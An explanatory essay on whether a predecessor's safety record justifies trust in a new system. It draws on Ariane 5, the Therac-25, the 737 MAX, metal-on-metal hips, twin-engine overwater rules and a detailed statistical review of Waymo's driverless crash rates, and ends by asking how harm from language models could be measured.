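### What aviation regulators ask of machine learning

Aviation regulators had not settled their requirements for AI by late 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its replies as of September, as AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June EASA also released draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

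In September, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators about its approach. Applicants should state what the system is for and its operating domain. They should show that the training data represent that domain, and test the system in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. They also have to control which version is in use, and watch for worse performance or changes in the data once the system enters service. EASA wants evidence about the training as well as the finished product, because the model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". None of its suggested questions for applicants is about how well an earlier model performed.

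Describing the operating domain is hard. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a method for doing so and applies it to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data. The resulting description was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task. Such detail would also help an assessor judge a no-worse-than claim, because it shows which conditions the old record covered.

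The FAA set out its approach to AI in a 2024 roadmap, which states principles and leaves detailed requirements to later guidance and industry standards. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. Engineers can test a learned system before approval and treat any retrained version as new, but a learning system would need checking for as long as it operates. The FAA wants to begin with low-risk uses and apply the experience to riskier ones. But a clean record in predicting when parts need maintenance, for example, would be weak evidence about software that helps to fly the aircraft.

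## What happened when records were carried over to new designs?

Investigators have studied in detail several new systems that failed after their makers relied on an older system's record. These cases are a biased sample because investigators don't hold inquiries into reused parts that worked. The cases are good evidence of how relying on an older record goes wrong, but we would need to count successes and failures across many devices or aircraft to learn how often it does.

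### Guidance software from Ariane 4

Europe's Ariane 4 rocket first flew in 1988 and had failed three times by mid-1996, but never because of its guidance software. Engineers reused that software almost unchanged in the larger Ariane 5. The first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996, with four scientific satellites aboard.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a routine that aligned the guidance unit on the pad and did nothing useful after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could quickly resume an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

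Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. The routine stored a number related to that speed in a format with a maximum of 32,767. About 37 seconds into the flight, the number exceeded that limit, which shut down both guidance computers. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Engineers had looked for this kind of fault and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed its value could not get near the limit. That was true of Ariane 4, but the inquiry found no evidence that anyone had checked it against Ariane 5's planned flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the guidance unit's specification.

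The engineers also replaced the real guidance units with software models in their full-flight simulations. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. More Ariane 4 launches would not have helped, because none would have reached Ariane 5's horizontal speed so early in the flight. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

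### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated cancer patients with electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), took some of the software from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Hospitals had used the underlying designs of those machines safely without computers, and the computers only made them more convenient. Both earlier machines also had hardware interlocks, devices that stop the beam if the settings are wrong. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

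*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL thought testing had removed most programming errors, and that its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, ignored any that remained. The analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. The FDA let AECL sell the Therac-25 on the grounds that it was substantially equivalent to a machine already on the market.

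Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from the 11 machines in use, and three of them died from the overdoses or their complications. In the best-understood accidents, in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a correction made during that time reached one part of the software but not another, so the machine fired with incompatible settings. The first Tyler patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose) but probably received between 16,500 and 25,000.

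The clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before this happened. The fault appeared only when someone edited the settings quickly, as practised operators do, so the machine probably became more dangerous as its operators gained experience.

The Therac-20 had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, it sometimes blew fuses and tripped breakers three times a week after a new class arrived, then not at all for months. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students were triggering the bug by editing the settings in unusual ways. The interlocks had stopped the beam each time, so the blown fuses were near misses, though for years people saw them as a nuisance. The Therac-20's clean record was therefore evidence about its interlocks rather than its software. AECL reused some of that software in the Therac-25 but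 left out the interlocks.

AECL also made safety claims that no record supported. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the problem. It changed the design and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim as one reason they had not believed that an overdose caused their own patient's burns.

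Leveson and Turner warn that reusing software does not guarantee that a new system will be safe, even if the software has been used extensively. Engineers have continued to replace interlocks with software. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson wrote that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them.

### A familiar sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 had been in service for half a century when the FAA approved the 737 MAX as a derivative of it in 2017. The previous generation is one of the safest airliners ever built. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives it 0.08 fatal hull losses per million departures, or about one in 12 million. (A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.)

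The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made its nose tend to rise in some conditions. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like the earlier models. When a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

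The sensors were the same as on the previous generation, where a false reading could set off misleading warnings but could not make MCAS move the tail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules on derivative aircraft. Those rules focused on what the manufacturer had changed and what the changes affected. They did not cover unchanged parts that could affect a change, as the sensors could affect MCAS.

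Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a false reading as they had on earlier 737s, and did not formally check that assumption for an aircraft with MCAS. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. During development, Boeing extended MCAS from high-speed turns to low-speed flight and made it much more powerful, but did not update all the documents it gave the FAA. An earlier version of MCAS flew on a military tanker, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the two versions differed enough to warrant Boeing presenting the new one as novel.

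On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX triggered MCAS. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the tail's motor, and they landed safely. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the same aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing 157.

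The MAX had made fewer than a million flights by then, according to Statista's *Number of commercial jet fatal hull loss accidents worldwide*. If it had been as safe as the previous generation, the chance of two fatal hull losses in a million flights would have been about 0.3%. The MCAS faults explain why the earlier record was a poor guide to the MAX's safety. The first safety issue that FAA (2021) addressed in its review of Boeing's redesign was the reliance on a single sensor.

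### Metal-on-metal hips

Most artificial hips have a metal or ceramic ball that turns in a plastic socket. They have a long and mostly good record, but particles from the worn plastic can damage the surrounding bone. Hips with a metal ball in a metal socket were expected to wear less, and they wore very little in laboratory machines that imitate walking. They also allowed larger balls, which are less likely to slip out of place.

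In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR hip implant from DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, as substantially equivalent to earlier hip implants, without requiring a clinical trial. The ASR's cup was shallower than most. If a surgeon set it at a slightly wrong angle, the ball could press on the rim and scrape off particles of cobalt and chromium, which damage muscle and bone. Laboratory machines usually tested cups at good angles.

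DePuy recalled the hip in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of its two versions worldwide. By then, the joint registry for England and Wales, which tracks patients after surgery, showed that about 13% of patients with the version sold in America needed another operation within five years. Using data from the same registry, Alison Smith, Paul Dieppe and colleagues (2012) found the problem in other brands too. Among younger women, about 6% of large metal-on-metal hips needed replacing within five years, compared with 1.6% of ordinary metal-on-plastic ones.

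Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg (2013) traced the ASR hip implant's claims of equivalence back through a chain of 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. The chain included metal-on-metal hips from before 1976 that surgeons had since abandoned. A manufacturer could therefore rely on an old device's legal status without showing that patients had done well with that device.

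### How often does it go wrong?

Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen (2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had put in its most serious category. Of these, 80 (71%) were for devices cleared by equivalence and 21 were for devices that had gone through the FDA's full approval process. Far more devices reach the market by equivalence, so their larger share of recalls does not by itself show that this route is more dangerous. The FDA was clearing roughly 3,000 devices a year, so 80 serious recalls in five years is about one for every 190 clearances. Ralph Hall of the University of Minnesota similarly found that more than 99.5% of clearances had not led to a serious recall.

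Jonathan Dubin and colleagues (2021) later counted recalls of every severity for devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. Manufacturers had recalled about 11% of those cleared by equivalence and 27% of those with full approval. Regulators reserve full review mostly for the riskiest devices, such as heart valves and implanted defibrillators. That added risk, rather than the review itself, probably explains the higher recall rate, so comparing the two routes is weak evidence of how well equivalence works.

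Comparing devices that took the same route is more useful. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues (2023) looked at devices cleared by equivalence that had a serious recall between 2017 and 2021. About 44% had relied on a predecessor with a serious recall of its own. Devices with such a predecessor were about six times as likely to have a serious recall as devices without one. Some may have inherited a design flaw, while others may have been a type of device in which any fault is serious, such as pumps that deliver drugs into the blood. In both cases the predecessor's record was a useful warning, but the law generally let manufacturers cite a recalled device unless the authorities had forced it off the market.

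Recalls also undercount harm. Leveson and Turner cite a finding from the 1980s that the FDA heard of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that devices caused in hospitals. Reporting has since become stricter, but the share of clearances that went well is probably somewhat lower than Hall's figure suggests.

For aircraft, the figures from Boeing make it possible to compare successive versions of the same design.

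| Aircraft | Fatal hull losses to 2025 | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-100 and -200 | 51 | 0.87 |
| Boeing 737-300 to -500 | 21 | 0.27 |
| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | 11 | 0.08 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 |
| Airbus A320 family, original engines | 14 | 0.07 |
| Airbus A320neo family, new engines | 1 | 0.04 |

Before the MAX, the FAA had approved two generations of the 737 as derivatives, and each had about a third of the fatal accident rate of the one before. Part of that fall came from flying in general becoming safer. The A320neo is a closer comparison for the MAX, because Airbus also put larger engines on an existing design and airlines introduced it at about the same time. Its only fatal hull loss was a collision with a fire engine on a runway in Peru. So neither derivative status nor new engines alone can explain the MAX crashes.

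The MAX has since made more than six million flights without a fatal hull loss. By the 3/n rule, that record supports a claim of at most one fatal hull loss per two million flights. The MAX would need about six times as many flights without one to support a rate as low as its predecessor's.

### Two engines across the ocean

American rules from 1953 generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time, on one engine, of an airport. The piston engines of the day failed often. By the 1980s jet engines failed much less, and airlines wanted to fly twins directly across the Atlantic. Regulators extended the limit in stages:

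1. In 1985 the FAA set conditions for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport. The type of aircraft and engine needed a long service record, with no more than about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours across the world's fleet.
2. In 1988 it allowed 180 minutes if that rate was no more than about 0.02. An airline normally also needed a year's experience at 120 minutes.
3. In 1995 it allowed the new Boeing 777 to fly 180-minute routes from its first day in service. Boeing had replaced the missing service record with long tests of the engines and aircraft, including 1,000 simulated airline flights. European regulators were more cautious and began with 120 minutes.
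4. In 2007 it opened the way to routes beyond 180 minutes, for which the shutdown rate had to be about 0.01.

The stricter limits on shutdown rates more than made up for the longer distances. Suppose a flight lasts seven hours and engines fail independently. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that one engine stops is 2 × 7 × 0.00005, or 0.0007. The chance that the other stops during a two-hour diversion is 0.0001, so both engines stop on about one flight in 14 million. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and with a three-hour diversion, both stop on about one flight in 60 million.

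The old record was good evidence here because an engine in cruise runs in much the same way over the sea as over land. Millions of engine hours on flights near airports were therefore enough to measure the failure rate that mattered. Only the consequences of a failure changed, and regulators dealt with those separately, for example by requiring more backup electrical power and longer-lasting protection against cargo fires. They could also withdraw the permission if engines became less reliable.

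The arithmetic does not cover common-cause failures, in which a single cause stops more than one engine. In 1983 mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. All three stopped over the sea near Miami, and the crew restarted one just in time. The rules for twins therefore discourage airlines from having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines before a flight. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 leaked its fuel over the Atlantic and lost both engines, then glided to a runway in the Azores. Everyone survived both flights. No twin on these long routes has crashed because its second engine failed independently during a diversion.

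### Which failures could people have foreseen?

On Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX, the reused part worked as it always had. But Ariane 5's guidance software received an input that Ariane 4 had never produced, and a false sensor reading on the MAX had an effect that it could not have had on older 737s. Engineers could have found both problems with information they already had, by comparing Ariane 5's planned flight path with the limit on one variable and by asking how one sensor failure would affect the whole MAX aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design for the MAX.

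Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, since investigators know which of thousands of assumptions to examine. Regulators could help by recording, with each approval, which changes would undermine it. The FAA once did this for a different hazard on the 737. In 1997 it accepted the position of the rudder cables, which fragments of a broken engine might cut, but warned Boeing that new engines would require another review. That review took place for the MAX, and at least 18 FAA officials and specialists advised against accepting the design. Senior managers overruled them, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. This hazard played no part in the two crashes.

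The Therac-25's bug was harder to find. Edward Miller of the FDA wrote that testing is unlikely to reveal every error that depends on an operator's exact timing. But AECL could have guarded against the bug without finding it, because it knew it was removing interlocks. It could have checked how often those interlocks had stopped the beam on older machines, and kept them if it could not find out.

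Engineers could have foreseen that the hips might be dangerous, because surgeons knew from older designs that metal particles could harm patients. But only years of use could show how many patients would need another operation. A small trial would have revealed the problem. At a 13% rate, about 39 of 300 patients would have needed another operation within five years, compared with fewer than ten with ordinary hips.

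## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Driverless taxis are the best-measured case of a largely machine-learned system taking on a dangerous task. American driverless-car companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, the road safety agency, and one of them also publishes its mileage, so anyone can calculate its crash rate.

That company is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and by November 2026 ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes California had recorded that year. Waymo has most of the cars, so without the mileage this count shows little about their safety.

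### Waymo's own count

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It includes crashes that other people caused.

| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
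|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

The gap between 3 serious crashes for driverless cars and 58 for human drivers is too large to be due to chance. The 95% upper confidence bound on a count of three is 7.8, which is still 87% below the human figure. Rear-end collisions have fallen least, presumably because a driverless car can avoid running a red light but cannot stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

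The human figures come from a benchmark that Waymo's researchers build in four steps.

1. They take police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways (motorways).
2. They count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A taxi that crashes once in 100 miles is just as safe as they are, though it would look twice as dangerous beside the rate of one crash per 200 miles.
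3. They raise the human injury rate because, by NHTSA's estimate, about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
4. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more frequent in the dense parts of a city.

The third step raises the human injury rate by 47%. Without it, Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%.

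Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because the police records used for human drivers also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. This rule may still favour Waymo, because its cars' typical mistake is to stop where they shouldn't. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a case from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance. A driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's count excludes this crash because nothing touched its car.

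Such cases seem to be rare. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that injured someone or inflated an airbag, relying on Waymo's own reports. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24 something else ran into it.

### An independent count

IIHS, the road-safety institute that American insurers fund, made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers for July 2021 to December 2024. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers report about half of their crashes. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read and filtered the crash reports to account for this difference.

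1. They merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents involving all companies.
2. They removed incidents off public roads, incidents with the automation switched off, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. That left 736 with a usable description.
3. For each one they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159.
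4. Of those, 89 involved Waymo, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver.

Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

The comparison depends heavily on the filter. Waymo had 372 driverless crashes before the third step, or 7.4 per million miles, which is nearly twice the human rate. Waymo would match the human rate if just over half of those crashes were reportable, but the researchers judged that only 17% were. The reports show some police involvement in roughly 180 of the 736 crashes, close to the 159 that the researchers counted, which suggests that their judgement was about right.

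The results vary widely between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure is almost meaningless because it is based on two crashes in about 560,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance.

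In San Francisco, Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The two studies use very different human benchmarks for the city, as the next table shows. The middle column gives the IIHS rates with Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS | The same, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
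| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.86 | 6.71 |

After the correction, the benchmarks agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as the one from Teoh and colleagues. Most of that gap probably comes from the weighting by neighbourhood. They used the whole urban area, including its suburbs, while Waymo's cars spent much of their time in the dense centre.

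Waymo's choice seems fairer for a taxi that works downtown, though 3.6 is a large factor to depend on a statistical adjustment. With the lower San Francisco rate, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes across all five areas would be 71% instead of 82%. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes would still leave a 57% reduction.

### Objections to the comparison

Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty and so had no occupants to injure. About 19% of the crashes of empty cars injured someone or may have done so, compared with 45% of the crashes of occupied cars. If the empty cars had hurt people as often as the occupied ones, Waymo's rate of such crashes would have been about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore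 explain a modest part of the difference between Waymo's rate and the human rate.

Waymo's cars also seem to use slower streets. Nearly half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Both studies leave out freeways, and Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood may correct for some of the remaining difference. But neither study can correct for it fully, because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit for these areas. This is a bigger problem when comparing deaths than minor injuries, because speed matters most for deaths. Waymo's cars also seem to do more of their driving at night, which would bias the comparison against them. Of their crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

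Other critics object to the comparison with average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that it is measuring the effect of replacing existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, and add that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a car safe. To match Waymo, a good driver would need 82% fewer injury crashes than the average one. Newer cars do not explain the difference, since an insurance study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, found that it had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars.

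When a Waymo's software cannot interpret a situation, it can request advice from a remote employee. The crash record therefore reflects the cars and those employees together, much as the airline record reflects aircraft, crews and controllers. If hundreds of cars needed help at once, the requests could overwhelm the employees. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymos shut down during a San Francisco power cut. In April 2026, cars from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed.

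All of these rates depend on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. The difference in injury crashes would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its mileage more than fivefold, which is hard to believe. Smaller errors would change the percentages slightly.

A bigger gap in the evidence is the lack of data from other companies. IIHS found 41 reportable driverless crashes involving Waymo's former rival Cruise, but could not calculate a rate because it did not have Cruise's mileage. Tesla blacks out the descriptions in its crash reports. Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but China publishes no crash data for them. Companies with good records have the most reason to publish, so Waymo's rate is a poor guide to other companies' rates.

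### Has Waymo shown that its cars kill fewer people?

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock said a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. But Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars by late August 2026, and says Waymo was not considered at fault in any.

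- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo. Highways News' *San Francisco* reports that a passenger in another vehicle died.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, an empty Waymo slowed to turn into a car park and a motorcyclist hit it from behind. A passing car then struck the rider and drove off. Waymo's account to NHTSA appears in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11713*.
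- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a man who had walked into the road, and he fell against a Waymo in the opposite lane. The company says its car had seen him and slowed to about 5 miles an hour, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018 is not on the list because it had a safety driver. The 271 million miles include two fatal crashes, but not the Dallas crash, which happened after June and outside the five areas.

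Two deaths would raise Kalra and Paddock's requirement from 275 million miles to about 580 million. That test is too strict here because their human rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. A fairer comparison uses the IIHS data, in which human drivers in the areas covered were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, compared with Waymo's two.

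| What is counted | Fatal crashes | Miles | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All involvement, to June 2026 | 2 | 271 million | one per 43 million | one per 45 million |
| Only crashes where the car was at fault | 0 | 271 million | one per 90 million | one per 91 million, if drivers were at fault in half |
| All involvement, with Dallas added | 3 | about 305 million | one per 39 million | one per 45 million |
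| All involvement, January to June 2026 only | 0 | 101 million | one per 34 million | one per 45 million |

In the first row, Waymo's record narrowly fails to show that its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have had about a 6% chance of two fatal crashes or fewer. Waymo does better in the second row because that row leaves out the crashes its cars did not cause but still counts the ones human drivers did not cause. If those are also left out, and drivers were at fault in half of their fatal crashes, Waymo's record again fails to show that its cars are safer. The one-half share is a guess, and if the true share were two-thirds, the record would be good enough to show it.

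A single crash can change whether Waymo passes the test in the first row of the table. With two fatal crashes, it needed about 285 million miles to pass, a total it reached in late July if it kept up its spring pace. The Dallas crash raised the requirement to about 350 million. The table's figure of 305 million assumes the same pace and leaves out cities for which Waymo publishes no mileage. Someone who repeats the test every month and stops at the first pass will overstate how much the record proves.

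The human rate is uncertain too. It covers lorries, motorcycles and fast suburban roads, and the four areas in the IIHS study do not include Atlanta. If the human rate is lower on the streets Waymo uses, the evidence is weaker than it appears from the table.

The 95% fall in serious crashes also doesn't show whether deaths have fallen by the same percentage, because Waymo's count of three is too small. Given how serious crashes are defined, those three should include both fatal crashes. That would mean two in three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, compared with about one in ten for human drivers.

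Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, but it gives other reasons for optimism. Its cars don't drink or look at phones, and they are designed to keep to the speed limit. Its researchers also reconstructed real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, although they depend on the company's own simulator and cover only the kinds of crash that humans have.

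### Whose record is it after an update?

Many versions of the software drove the 271 million miles. Waymo pools their records because each version's record alone would have too few crashes to analyse, and it notes that researchers do the same for features like automatic braking. It relies on a separate approval process to decide whether each new version is safe enough.

Pooling matters little for injuries because Waymo drives about 50 million miles every three months. At its usual rate, it has about 34 injury crashes over that distance, so a doubling of the rate would soon be obvious. The reported reduction in injury crashes has also held steady, at 82% up to December 2025, up to March (Waymo, 2026) and up to June. On average, updates do not seem to have made the cars worse.

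The evidence on deaths depends mostly on whether the older miles still count. The last row of the table includes only the first half of 2026, when the cars drove 101 million miles in the five areas without a fatal crash. That record cannot rule out a rate a third higher than that of human drivers. A version that had run for one month, or about 17 million miles, could be eight times as dangerous as human drivers and still have a 5% chance of no fatal crashes. Anyone who wants to use the full 271 million miles has to claim that no major update since then made the cars more dangerous, and has to make a similar claim about every city that Waymo adds.

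### Failures that the averages hide

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main American competitor in 2023. On 2 October that year a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ended up on top of her. The car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company stopped driverless operation everywhere within days. The crash counts also depend on companies reporting honestly, and NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

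The car should have stayed still after this collision, although pulling over is right after most. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have learned from the case and made its own cars slower to move after a crash. In November 2025 a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona. The car ran over his foot, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until rescuers lifted the car off.

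In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Such a recall usually means a software update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles an hour to 6 before the impact.

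A second fix failed on the freeways, which Waymo's driverless service had begun using in 2025.

- In April and May 2026 Waymo recorded 13 incidents of cars entering closed construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. It took its cars off freeways in May.
- In June it recalled 3,871 cars over the problem, and Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts this as its sixth recall. It changed the software and later returned to freeways.
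- From 1 October to 6 November there were eight more incidents involving closed lanes, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. On 5 November three Waymos drove into the same roadworks near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic near San Francisco.
- On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless cars there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then left freeways in every state.
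- On 19 November it filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one concerns the closed lanes and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they add nothing to its crash rate. They also could not have affected the 95% and 82% figures, which cover only surface streets. The DMV treated these near misses as aviation regulators do at their best, by grounding the fleet before anyone was hurt.

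The case of the three cars near Burlingame looks like a common-cause failure, because Waymo's cars share their software. Treating the fleet's miles as independent is therefore risky.

The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Neither a crash rate nor a list of incidents is enough, because Waymo has not published how many closed lanes its cars correctly avoided. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need 3,000 closures without a mistake, all with the same software, to show that its cars wrongly enter at most one closed lane in 1,000.

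## What record do general-purpose AI systems have so far?

No one can yet calculate a rate of harm for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the way anyone can calculate Waymo's crashes per mile. The same is true of agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out tasks. Calculating a rate would require a definition of harm, a count of the times it happened, and a count of the conversations or tasks in which it could have happened. The evidence so far consists of lists of incidents, which don't include the total number of conversations or tasks, and test results, which measure failure but seldom harm.

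### Incidents without exposure

The main public lists of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, gather news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the number of entries can rise because journalists report more, because people use AI more, or because each use has become more dangerous. If reported incidents tripled while use quadrupled, harm per use would have fallen by a quarter, provided the press still reported the same share of incidents. But for most kinds of AI harm, there are no public figures on use.

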